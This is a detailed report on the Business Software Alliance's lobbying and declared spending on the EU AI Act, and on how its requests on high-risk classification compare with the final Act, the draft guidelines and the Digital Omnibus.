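# The Business Software Alliance's lobbying and declared spending on the EU AI Act

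## What is the BSA, and what does the AI Act regulate?

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) is a trade association of companies that sell software to other businesses. Its members include Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Oracle and SAP. It is based in Washington, DC, and has a policy team in Brussels. Since 2021, the BSA has lobbied on the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which applies to much of what these companies make.

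Organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their lobbying costs, staff and subjects in the Transparency Register, a public database. The BSA's declaration matters because its member companies can lobby through the association as well as under their own names. Some of them develop the AI models that the Act regulates, and many more build AI into products. Anyone who looks only at what Microsoft or IBM declares for itself will miss the lobbying done through the BSA.

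### From software piracy to AI policy

Six software companies founded the association in 1988: Aldus, Ashton-Tate, Autodesk, Lotus, Microsoft and WordPerfect. They wanted to fight software piracy abroad, strengthen intellectual property protection and lower trade barriers, according to a short notice in The Boston Globe, *Business Firms Unite* (14 October 1988). They opened an office in Washington and appointed a local lawyer as president.

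The BSA has given two founding years. Its US tax return, *Form 990*, for the year to September 2024 lists 1988 as the year of formation, but a press release about its name gives 1998 (BSA, 2025). The newspaper notice confirms 1988, and 1998 looks like a one-digit error.

The BSA has changed its name more than once. The Globe called the new body the Business Software *Association*, which was either the paper's mistake or a name the founders soon changed. It was then called the Business Software Alliance until 2012, when it began trading as "BSA | The Software Alliance", the name on its papers from the years when the EU negotiated the AI Act. In late 2024 its board approved a return to "Business Software Alliance", and the change took effect in January 2025.

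For much of its history, the BSA's main opponents were users of its members' software. Robert Holleyman, then its head, told a US Senate committee that the worst piracy had traditionally come from companies, governments and other organisations that made extra copies for internal use (Holleyman, 2005). Counterfeits, many from Asia, were a second and growing problem.

The BSA still took about 3,200 enforcement actions against companies over unlicensed software in the year to September 2024, according to its tax return, and settlements brought in a little over a third of its revenue. But it now gives this work less emphasis. An older self-description put compliance programmes ahead of public policy, while the current one opens with artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and cloud computing and mentions unlicensed software only in the last sentence. AI is also the first policy subject listed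 on the tax return, before data transfers, privacy and trade.

### The members

The BSA (2026) listed 46 companies as members in a footnote to comments it sent to the European Data Protection Board in August about a template for reporting data breaches. This is the newest available list, but it may be incomplete because the BSA wrote that its members "include" these companies.

| Main line of business | Members |
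|---|---|
| AI models, alone or with a wide range of other products | Cohere, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Documents and collaboration | Adobe, Asana, Atlassian, Box, Docusign, Dropbox, Notion, Zoom |
| Business administration, sales and staff | Amadeus, Avalara, HubSpot, Oracle, Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow, Shopify, TriNet, Workday, Zendesk |
| Design and engineering | Autodesk, Bentley Systems, Dassault Systèmes, Graphisoft, MathWorks, PTC, Siemens Industry Software |
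| Data, security, networks and IT operations | Akamai, Alteryx, Cisco, Cloudflare, Cohesity, Databricks, Datadog, Elastic, Kyndryl, Okta, PagerDuty, Palo Alto Networks, Rubrik, TrendAI, Veeam |
| Professional services | EY |

The BSA's membership has changed since it lobbied on the original bill. OpenAI joined in July 2024, after the negotiations had ended and weeks before the Act entered into force (BSA, 2024). Cohere had joined within the previous year. Five more companies, including Amadeus and Veeam, joined in autumn 2025 (BSA, 2025). It would therefore be wrong to treat a BSA paper from 2021 or 2022 as representing OpenAI's interests.

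### Where Microsoft and IBM sit

Microsoft was a founder of the BSA, as was Lotus, which IBM bought in 1995. Microsoft and IBM now each have a seat on the board of directors, to which global members are entitled. According to the BSA's *Global Membership* page, global members also get a vote on strategic direction, a voice in regional policy committees, including one for Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EMEA), and representation on a Global Policy Council, which the BSA describes as the "decision-making body" for its policy work worldwide. Another class, regional membership, gives a company access to the BSA's policy programmes in one or two regions.

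The BSA's undated *Board of Directors* page lists 37 companies with seats. Autodesk's chief legal officer chairs the board. Most of the other directors are also senior lawyers, but Microsoft's is Fred Humphries, its corporate vice president for US government affairs. IBM's entry names no director. The seat may simply be vacant, since Michelle Browdy, IBM's longtime general counsel, was a director in the year to September 2024. OpenAI is a global member but isn't listed on the page.

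Formally, Microsoft and IBM each have one of the 37 seats on the BSA's board. The US tax form requires an association to explain any material differences in voting rights between directors, and the BSA reported none, which suggests that Microsoft's vote counts for as much as Asana's.

Votes may not be the only way members influence the BSA. An old Tech Monitor report, from when Microsoft supplied software for around 90% of the world's computers, described the company as a heavy funder of the BSA and mentioned a debate about whether the association acted for Microsoft alone. It also cited a Mother Jones report that Novell and IBM's Lotus unit would leave BSA programmes in Asia and Latin America because they thought the programmes were partisan. This evidence is second-hand and concerns anti-piracy work decades ago. It is poor evidence about lobbying on the AI Act, since the BSA's membership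 is now much broader, but it shows that members have disagreed about whom the BSA serves.

The BSA does not publish how its members agree on a policy position today. Its pages on membership and governance do not explain whether the Global Policy Council decides by majority or by consensus, who writes the first draft, or what happens when a large member objects. Its governing documents, which it provides on request, might answer some of these questions. A BSA paper is good evidence of what the association asked for, but it does not prove that Microsoft or IBM wrote or supported a given line.

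### The Brussels team

The BSA has few people working on European policy. Thomas Boué leads the work from Brussels and represents the industry before European and national policymakers, according to a conference biography, CPDP's *Thomas Boué*. By August 2026 his title was Vice President and Director General, Policy – EMEA. Hadrien Valembois joined in July 2021, less than three months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The BSA (2021) presented his hiring as an expansion of its policy team. He has since become a director and written about the Act for the BSA.

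A third member of the team, Matteo Quattrocchi, had AI as one of his main subjects and had previously worked at the US Mission to the EU. His BSA profile, *Matteo Quattrocchi*, dates from before the change of name, so he may have left since. An equally old BSA staff page shows the same team structure, with one director general and two directors for the region. The BSA also paid TB Technology, a Brussels firm, for policy work, and the firm was among its five best-paid contractors in the year to September 2024.

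### Why the division of duties matters to these companies

Several companies usually shape business software before anyone uses it on a real case. Suppose an employer wants help sorting job applications. One company trains a language model, a second builds the model into a personnel system and sells it, and the employer then sets its own criteria and runs the system on its applicants. If the system marks down older people, the cause could be the model, the product or the employer's settings, and no single company can see all three.

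The AI Act deals with this by assigning roles. A *provider* develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In the example the first company is the provider of a model, the second is the provider of a system and the employer is a deployer. Most of the work of testing and documenting a risky system falls on its provider. (In the Commission's original proposal the deployer was the "user", a word that also appears in lobbying papers of the time.)

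Under Article 25, a customer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. The original provider must then cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one.

A few definitions therefore determine how much compliance work a software company with thousands of business customers must do itself, how much it can leave to those customers, and whether it is responsible for uses it never saw. In the BSA's June 2025 post *AI Refill*, Valembois listed responsibility along this chain among the open questions about the Act. He added that the coming guidelines on high-risk systems would directly affect members whose AI is used for sensitive purposes "from hiring to public services".

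The members' interests only partly align. A developer that only sells models benefits when legal duties shift to the companies that adapt those models, while those companies benefit when the duties shift to the developer. Microsoft and IBM do both kinds of business.

### What the AI Act regulates

The Act mostly regulates AI systems according to their *intended purpose*, meaning the use the provider intends, as shown in the system's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The same text classifier might face almost no legal requirements as a spam filter but many as a tool for ranking job applicants.

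**Prohibited uses.** Article 5 bans a short list of practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work or in schools (except for medical or safety reasons). The police may use live facial recognition in public places only in narrowly defined cases.

**High-risk systems.** Article 6 provides two routes into this group, which bears the strictest duties short of a ban.

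- The first route is through products. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Medical devices, machinery and lifts are examples.
- The second route is through uses. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Software for recruitment and for judging creditworthiness comes in here, which is why this route matters more to most BSA members.

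An Annex III system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself and must document it. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk.

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout each system's life, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and carry out a conformity assessment before sale. Deployers have fewer duties. They must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs and keep its logs. Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

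Article 50 sets transparency duties that apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes.

**General-purpose AI models.** A *general-purpose AI (GPAI) model*, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. Because such a model has no single intended purpose, the Act gives it separate rules. Its provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

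Some GPAI models carry what the Act calls *systemic risk*, and the open-source exemption does not apply to them. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), but the Commission can designate models below that threshold too. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering.

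### How the Act came about

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each settle a position on the proposal. The two then meet with the Commission in a closed negotiation, called a *trilogue*, to agree on one text. So lobbyists had several versions of the AI Act to try to influence.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
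| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its position |
| 14 June 2023 | The Parliament adopts its position |
| 8 December 2023 | Trilogue negotiators reach a provisional deal |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The prohibitions start to apply |
| 2 August 2025 | The rules for GPAI models start to apply |

The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for GPAI models. The Council added provisions on "general purpose AI systems" in 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, and the Parliament added duties for "foundation models" the following June. The trilogue turned these into the present rules. The BSA's papers on GPAI therefore start later than its papers on high-risk systems, and their terms change from year to year.

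The Act's rules apply in stages after its entry into force. Providers of GPAI models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, and those for systems classified as high-risk through Annex I from August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a proposal to amend the Act, reopened those high-risk dates, and negotiators reached political agreement on it in May 2026.

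## How much lobbying does the BSA declare, and whom has it met?

We have not found the most important figure, the BSA's cost band in the Transparency Register, for any year since 2020. We also do not know how many lobbyists and Parliament passes it declares, or whether its entry names the AI Act. One place to start looking is LobbyFacts, a website that keeps register data going back to 2012.

The BSA's German and American filings contain figures, as do some of its members' EU entries, but these figures measure other things and cannot replace the missing band.

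### What a cost band measures

Organisations in the EU Transparency Register estimate their own lobbying costs and declare them as a range. The register's *Guidelines* make each registrant responsible for the accuracy of its entry. The secretariat screens new applications and may later ask how a registrant reached its estimate.

The estimate should include lobbyists' pay, a share of rent and office costs, events, publications, travel and outside consultants. If TB Technology, the BSA's Brussels contractor, lobbied the EU institutions on its behalf, the BSA should name the firm in the register and count its fees.

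The figures are always somewhat old because each spending band covers the registrant's last financial year with closed accounts. The BSA's financial year ends on 30 September. If the BSA uses the same year for the EU register, an entry updated in June 2023, when the Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act, would have covered spending only up to September 2022.

A band also covers all of a registrant's EU lobbying. Registrants name the main laws they try to influence, but they do not have to state how much they spent on each. Two hypothetical associations could both declare €600,000 to €699,999, even if one sent a single comment on the AI Act and spent the rest of its money on cloud security and data transfers, while the other had every lobbyist work on the Act all year.

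Adding the BSA's costs to those of its members would also count some money twice. Under the guidelines, companies should count part of their trade association fees as lobbying costs. If an association spends 60% of its time on EU lobbying, each member should declare 60% of its fee. The association then declares its own spending, which comes largely from the same fees, so money that Microsoft pays the BSA for lobbying in Brussels can appear in both entries. The register allows this because the alternative might understate what an organisation spends.

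### The BSA's German and American filings

Germany's lobby register covers lobbying of the federal parliament (the Bundestag) and the federal government. For the year to September 2025, the BSA declared lobbying costs of €130,001 to €140,000 and the equivalent of 1.5 full-time lobbyists, according to the Bundestag Lobbyregister (2026). Three years earlier, it declared €120,001 to €130,000, according to the Bundestag Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023). The current entry names three people who lobby for the BSA in Germany: Thomas Boué, who leads its European work; Victoria Espinel, its chief executive; and Aaron Cooper, its vice president for policy.

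The BSA lists two specific measures in Germany, the AI Act and an EU certification scheme for the security of cloud services. Lobbying in Berlin can affect an EU law because the German government has a vote in the Council. In late 2023 Germany was one of three governments that resisted rules for foundation models, according to *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023), a statement by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy.

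However, the BSA's description of its work on the Act is out of date. In it, the BSA still urges the EU's legislators to keep a risk-based approach in the final version, although it last updated the entry in March 2026, more than a year and a half after the Act entered into force. The entry is therefore good evidence that the BSA lobbied on the Act in Germany at some point, but weak evidence that it spent money doing so in 2024–25.

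Registrants in Germany must name any member that pays more than €10,000 and more than 10% of total dues. In its German entry, the BSA names only Microsoft, so Microsoft pays a larger share of the dues than any other member, although it has only one board seat.

However, the total used to calculate that share looks wrong. The BSA declared dues of €24,140,001 to €24,150,000 for the year to September 2025. Its US tax return shows programme revenue of $24,147,028 for the year to September 2023. That number falls within the declared euro range, so someone may have entered an old dollar amount as euros.

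Programme revenue also includes money other than dues. In the year to September 2024, it was $27.2 million out of total revenue of $29.3 million. Settlements over unlicensed software brought in more than a third of total revenue, so most of the settlement money must be counted in programme revenue, and dues must have been below $20 million. If the German total is too high, another large member may also pay more than a tenth of the real total.

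The US return covers all of the BSA's work worldwide, including its work against piracy. In the year to September 2024, the BSA spent $30.3 million, including $13.5 million on pay and benefits, and lost about $1 million. The return also carries forward to the following year an estimate of $769,955 for non-deductible lobbying, a US tax category, with no separate line for the EU.

### What its members and the wider industry declare

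The table below compares two BSA members, Microsoft and SAP, with the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), another American trade association that lobbies in Brussels. The figures come from LobbyFacts' *Microsoft Corporation* (2024) and *ITI* (2024), and from its page on SAP. ITI and SAP may have updated their entries since. IBM's entry has not been checked.

| Organisation | Financial year | Declared EU lobbying costs | Lobbyists (full-time equivalent) | Parliament passes | High-level Commission meetings, all subjects |
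|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | July 2023–June 2024 | €7,000,000–7,999,999 | 6.7 | 7 | 221 |
| ITI | December 2022–November 2023 | €600,000–699,999 | 6 | 5 | 61 |
| SAP | January–December 2023 | €400,000–499,999 | 7.25 | 3 | 44 |

SAP declares more lobbyists than Microsoft but less than a tenth of the costs. Microsoft's declared costs come to over €1 million per full-time lobbyist, compared with €100,000 to €117,000 for ITI and €55,000 to €69,000 for SAP. Microsoft may spend far more on consultants, campaigns and association fees, and the companies may also read the rules differently. SAP's figure seems low, since it should cover a lobbyist's pay, office and travel as well as a share of SAP's association fees, but the entry does not explain it. These differences are too large for anyone to work out the BSA's costs from the size of its Brussels team.

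Microsoft's declared lobbying spending was still about €7 million in May 2026, 40% more than in 2020, according to *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) by LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns for stricter lobbying rules. Amazon declared €9 million and Meta at least €10 million.

The digital industry as a whole declared €151 million in lobbying spending in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023 and €97 million in 2021. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* reported these totals from a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. They cover lobbying on every subject, from AI to competition law. LobbyControl's 2026 figure for the sector, €73 million, is much lower because it includes only organisations that declare at least €1 million. It covers both companies and trade associations, so it may count some membership fees twice.

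### How reliable the declared costs are

Watchdogs have found signs that some declared totals are too high and others too low. LobbyControl examined 189 corporate registrants that declared at least €1 million and judged at least 16 of the totals implausibly high. It removed those 16 from its published ranking, leaving 173 organisations. LobbyControl campaigns against corporate lobbying and would have an interest in large totals, so its decision to remove these entries makes the finding more credible.

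LobbyControl also suspects that some of the larger corporate lobby groups declare too little. This is harder for outsiders to show because only the registrant has the calculation behind its band. LobbyControl argues that the register has too few staff to verify entries and that only a legally binding register would allow meaningful penalties. Currently, the secretariat can remove an organisation that breaks the code of conduct and ban it from registering again for up to two years. Removal can hurt a lobbyist because Commissioners and their cabinets (private offices) may meet only registered organisations.

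### Which meetings had to be public

Besides spending figures, the public record includes some of the EU institutions' meetings with lobbyists, but the disclosure rules were much looser during the AI Act negotiations than they are now.

| Institution | During most of the negotiations on the AI Act | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Commissioners, cabinet members and directors-general published their meetings | About 1,500 officials publish meetings and minutes |
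| Parliament | Only rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs had to declare meetings | All MEPs and their assistants must declare them |
| Council | National diplomats had no EU duty to declare meetings | Each member state decides its own rules |

A rapporteur is the member of the European Parliament (MEP) who leads its work on a bill, and shadow rapporteurs follow the bill for the other political groups.

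Until the Commission's change in January 2025, the duty to disclose meetings covered around 400 top officials (Euronews, 2025). It excluded managers below the level of director-general, including those in DG CNECT, the department in charge of drafting the AI Act. The public lists also revealed little about what people discussed. A document obtained for *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, a Corporate Europe Observatory report (Schyns, 2023), shows that Microsoft's lobbyists spoke with Roberto Viola, the head of DG CNECT, in July 2021 about the draft Act and its possible effect on start-ups.

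Parliament's old rules on declaring meetings did not cover assistants, who often do the drafting. One assistant told Schyns that successful lobbyists "realise that it is more productive to meet with the assistant". Some MEPs who had to declare their meetings did so only after Schyns contacted them. Two shadow rapporteurs on the AI Act, both from the Identity and Democracy group, declared none.

Transparency International EU's *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in* found that recorded meetings were up 314% compared with a similar period in the previous term, and attributed the increase largely to the new, wider duty to record them. A rise in an organisation's recorded meetings between 2022 and 2025 is therefore poor evidence that it lobbied more.

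The new records also have gaps. MEPs may still meet unregistered organisations, and they do not always log a lobbyist under its official name, according to Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* (2026). MEPs might enter the BSA as "BSA", "The Software Alliance" or "Business Software Alliance", so a search for one name could miss meetings logged under another.

Lobbying remains less visible in the Council than in the Commission or Parliament. Schyns found that many member states had no register in which the public could trace meetings between government and business. Germany now has a lobby register, but the BSA's entry lists costs, staff and subjects without any meetings.

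### The BSA's known contacts on the AI Act

This report has not checked the BSA's logged meetings on AI with Commissioners, cabinets, directors-general and MEPs, which does not mean there were none. The places to look are the register and Integrity Watch, a database run by Transparency International EU. The database has included meetings with Commission managers since the disclosure rules widened, as Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access?* (2025) explains.

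Two events from the BSA's own calendar do show contact with the Parliament while it was working on the Act.

On 16 March 2022 the BSA held an online roundtable called "Europe's Ambitious AI Act" for staff of the European Parliament and the US Congress. BSA's *Virtual Event* (2022), the announcement, describes the roundtable series as a nonpartisan forum where staff could talk with experts from enterprise software companies. Parliamentary assistants did not have to declare such contacts at the time, and the event is public knowledge only because the BSA advertised it.

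On 10 May 2022 the BSA hosted a roundtable with Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian MEP from the liberal Renew group. He and Brando Benifei were the Parliament's two rapporteurs on the AI Act, so few people had more say over its text. The BSA's notice of the event, *EU* (2022), lists Matteo Quattrocchi of its Brussels team as the speaker and the AI Act as a topic.

The roundtable came before the June 2022 deadline for amendments, when MEPs could still propose changes to almost any part of the bill. They submitted thousands. But an invitation to exchange views does not show what the BSA asked Tudorache for, which companies attended or whether he changed his mind about anything. As a rapporteur, he had to declare his meetings with lobbyists, but I have not checked whether he declared this one.

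Lists of meetings leave out other forms of lobbying, such as the open letter the BSA organised in September 2022 against the Council's plans for general-purpose AI. The register's rules treat open letters and events as lobbying, so the BSA should include their cost in its declared spending band.

### The 565 meetings with business

The best-known count of lobbying on the AI Act is by Schyns, based on meetings that MEPs had published by 16 January 2023. Of 1,012 meetings on AI, 391 were with companies and 174 with trade associations, together 56% of the total. Another 130 were with civil society organisations, and most of the rest were with public bodies or with academics and think tanks.

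Schyns counted 565 meetings whose title or related file mentioned artificial intelligence in any language, or AIDA, a parliamentary committee on AI. Some may have had little to do with the AI Act, so the summary carried by PYMNTS is too narrow in describing the 565 as meetings "on the AI Act". Most MEPs and all assistants did not have to report their meetings, so the true number of meetings on AI was probably higher.

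Google had the most meetings, with 28. Microsoft came third with 14, behind the consumer organisation BEUC. The BSA is not among the ten organisations with the most meetings, where the lowest count is nine, so MEPs had logged at most nine meetings on AI with the BSA under any one name. The count excludes any meetings they did not log, and it does not indicate how many Microsoft meetings covered positions the company shared with the BSA.

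Business's share of the meetings grew as the negotiations went on. In 2023, 66% of MEPs' meetings on the AI Act were with corporate interests, according to a later count by Corporate Europe Observatory. This figure is not fully comparable with the earlier 56%, which covered AI in general. The group also found that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with corporate interests.

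The meetings of the MEPs who handled the Digital Omnibus on AI have not been checked either. Earlier, while preparing the wider package of changes to digital laws that includes this proposal, the Commission held five workshops that it called "reality checks". LobbyControl counted 138 attendees, of which 114 were companies and 9 were civil society organisations. It is not yet clear whether the BSA took part.

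## What has the BSA asked for on high-risk AI systems, and what did it get?

Since 2021, the BSA has argued that the AI Act's strictest duties should depend on what a provider designed a system to do and whether that use could seriously harm anyone. It says that if the law instead covers broad fields such as employment, ordinary business software will carry obligations meant for dangerous systems. In a July 2025 press release, Hadrien Valembois of the BSA's Brussels team said that classification should reflect "what the system is designed and used to do".

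The BSA has got a good part of what it wanted. The final Act exempts some systems that the Commission's first draft treated as high-risk, and the Digital Omnibus on AI has delayed the high-risk rules by 12 to 16 months. But the omnibus also added duties between companies in the AI supply chain, which the BSA opposed, and the Commission's draft guidelines leave less room for exemptions than the BSA would like.

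### The 2021 requests

The BSA welcomed the Commission's proposal on the day it appeared. In a statement from the BSA (2021), Thomas Boué called the focus on high-risk uses "a sound approach".

In its 2021 response to the proposal, the BSA asked for the list of sensitive uses in Annex III to describe specific scenarios rather than whole sectors. Its main example was employment, where the proposal counted AI for "task allocation" as high-risk. The BSA said this could include software that routes phone calls.

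The final Act lists task allocation as high-risk only when it depends on people's behaviour or personal traits, so software that passes a call to the next free employee is outside the category. But the BSA's example also included "predictive behavioral routing", and a system that assigns calls according to how each employee behaves could still be high-risk.

Several other requests from the same paper can be compared with the final Act:

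| The BSA's request in 2021 | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Soften the demand for data "free of errors and complete" | Data must meet this standard "to the best extent possible" |
| Soften the demand that people overseeing a system "fully understand" it | They must be able to "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limits |
| Specify which risks providers must manage | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
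| Keep self-assessment for most systems | Most Annex III systems still need no outside assessment |
| Take the meaning of "safety component" from existing product laws | The Act has its own definition |
| Avoid giving authorities access to source code | Authorities can get access, but only after other checks prove insufficient |

### A recruitment tool under Article 6

The Commission's 2021 text classified every AI system listed in Annex III as high-risk, and the list included AI for "screening or filtering applications". A tool that sorts job applications by whether they meet an employer's requirements would therefore have been high-risk, even if a recruiter then decided whom to interview.

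It is unclear whether the BSA's 2021 paper would have changed this result. The paper called the employment category too broad but offered no replacement wording, and it did not ask for a general exemption for low-risk systems in Annex III.

In early 2023, the BSA joined thirteen other industry groups, including the car makers' association ACEA and the retail association EuroCommerce, in a paper to the Parliament. According to Mangin's *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament*, they wanted to keep the proposal's risk-based approach "while defining 'high-risk' in a way that reflects it". They also wanted a definition of AI in line with the OECD's work, and the final Act's definition follows the OECD's closely. The reported request on high-risk systems was a principle that almost any negotiator could accept, and it included no test for deciding which systems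 to leave out.

That September, during the trilogue, the BSA called for a "precise and feasible" definition of high-risk use cases, as reported in Agence Europe's *AI Act', Business Software Alliance calls on co-legislators to clarify certain definitions* (2023). By then, both the Council and the Parliament had included exemptions in their negotiating positions. The Council exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The Parliament exempted systems that posed no significant risk, but required providers to notify an authority, which could object. The BSA's September paper could therefore have affected the wording of the exemption, but it did not introduce the idea.

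Under the final Article 6(3), an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
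- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

None of these exempts a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance at work. A recruitment tool that only converts CVs into a common format could qualify for the exemption, but one that scores applicants on how well they are likely to do the job could not, however carefully a recruiter checks the scores. A tool that sorts applicants by experience is harder to classify, and the BSA has since concentrated on cases like this.

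Civil society groups objected that providers would decide for themselves whether their systems were exempt, so harmful systems could avoid scrutiny. The concern is reasonable, since a provider saves money by finding its own system exempt. The final Act dropped the Parliament's proposal that an authority check these decisions in advance. Instead, the provider must register the system in an EU database and show its documented assessment to authorities on request. Authorities can fine a provider if they find that it misclassified a system to get around the rules.

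### The Commission's guidelines

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, with practical examples, by February 2026. In its July 2025 submission, the BSA asked the Commission to keep intended purpose as the deciding factor and not to treat every flexible business tool like a general-purpose AI model. It also said cybersecurity tools should not count as high-risk just because they process sensitive inputs.

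The BSA proposed a test for when a customer has "substantially modified" a system and so becomes its provider. The customer would have to deliberately change the system's intended purpose or core capabilities in a way that materially increases reasonably foreseeable risks.

The Commission issued draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, more than three months late. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) pointed out that the guidelines will not be binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), another law firm's briefing, describes them as a likely benchmark for the authorities that enforce the Act.

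The draft still classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose, as the BSA wanted. But according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises technology companies, if a provider does not clearly exclude high-risk uses, its system's intended purpose may be taken to include them. Broad disclaimers and generic contract clauses do not help. This matters for an AI office assistant that can both summarise reports and compare job applicants.

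The BSA answered in July 2026 with a long list of changes, set out in the BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026). The most important ones for business software are these:

- **Sorting applications.** A tool that decides whether an applicant has the required experience should count as performing a narrow procedural task, if a recruiter set the criteria beforehand and reviews the result.
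- **Material influence.** The guidelines should set objective thresholds. Tools that summarise material or supply reference documents should fall below them, as should tools whose output needs "substantive human interpretation".
- **Recruitment.** The category should cover only AI that directly supports decisions about individual candidates. Drafting and distributing job postings should be outside it.
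- **Contract limits.** If a provider uses contracts or acceptable-use policies to limit high-risk uses of a general-purpose system, the system should not be high-risk. A customer that uses it for such a purpose anyway should become the provider.
- **Honest mistakes.** During a transition period, authorities should not treat a good-faith misuse of the exemption as an attempt to evade the law.

The first request, which would exempt a version of the recruitment tool described above, is hard to reconcile with Article 6(3). A label of "insufficient experience" can determine whose application gets a serious reading, and deciding whether an unusual career meets a criterion often takes judgement. The BSA's example also leaves out the ban on exempting systems that profile people. The draft gives a more modest example of an exempt tool, software that organises the information in CVs so recruiters can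 search it.

Part of the recruitment request also conflicts with the Act. Annex III lists AI that places targeted job advertisements, so the Commission cannot use guidelines to exclude all distribution of job postings. It could confirm that drafting a posting does not count as placing a targeted advertisement.

The request about contracts has a better basis, because a provider often cannot see what its customers do with a flexible tool. Other industries have raised the same problem. AFME, which represents banks and other financial firms, wants the guidelines to clarify that a high-risk use does not become part of a system's intended purpose just because the provider did not exclude it. The BSA goes further and wants a written exclusion to be enough to keep a use out of the intended purpose. Under the Act, intended purpose also depends on sales material. If it depended only on the contract,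 a company could market an assistant to personnel departments and exclude recruitment in the small print.

Beyond its requests on employment, the BSA wants the guidelines to state that standard security products, such as threat detection and identity management, are not high-risk. It wants providers of AI used in critical infrastructure to have to register only if they knowingly sell to a customer that the authorities have identified as critical and that has told them of that status. It also says that software that labels a text as positive, neutral or negative should not count as emotion recognition.

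### Whether human review makes a system safer

Several of these requests depend on a person checking the system's output. The BSA argues that an AI system should not count as a safety component if a person reviews its output and the system cannot directly control the equipment it analyses. DIHK, the umbrella organisation of Germany's chambers of commerce, has made a similar argument about systems under human oversight.

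Human review can catch errors, but people tend to rely too much on automated advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates with help from simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Recruiters in real hiring may have more time and more at stake, but the simulated AI closely resembles the tool that the BSA wants to exempt. The experiment suggests that a reviewer can pass on a system's bias instead of correcting it.

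The same problem can arise with physical safety. The BSA gives the example of AI that analyses water pressure in a city's supply and only advises the operator. If the system misses a dangerous drop and the operator relies on it, the fact that it doesn't control the supply directly offers little protection. Backup alarms would help more, and the BSA asks the Commission to take backup systems into account.

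Using human review as grounds for exemption also creates a practical difficulty. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help the people overseeing them stay aware of "automation bias", its term for over-reliance on a system's output, but providers of exempt systems have no such duty. Under the Commission's draft, human involvement can support an exemption but does not guarantee one.

### The dispute over components

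In September 2026, the BSA sharpened its criticism of the guidelines, which were still in draft. Its *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026) objects that the draft would make any AI system high-risk if another company combined it with high-risk tools.

Wilson Sonsini describes a narrower rule, under which several AI systems count as one for classification if they form a larger system and each one's output influences decisions. An employer's software supplier that combines a simple CV reader with a ranking tool therefore cannot claim an exemption for the CV reader alone.

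The BSA worries that the company that made the CV reader would then be responsible for the whole product. That does not necessarily follow, because the Act normally treats the company that sells the combined system under its own name as the provider. But the BSA has a fair point that the guidelines should make this clear, since a component maker may not know how others use its product.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

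In November 2025, while the guidelines were late, the Commission proposed amending the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The BSA welcomed the proposal as "a constructive first step". In *Digital Omnibus Moves EU Digital Regulation in the Right Direction* (2025), it singled out two changes: linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of technical standards, and allowing companies to process sensitive personal data to reduce bias.

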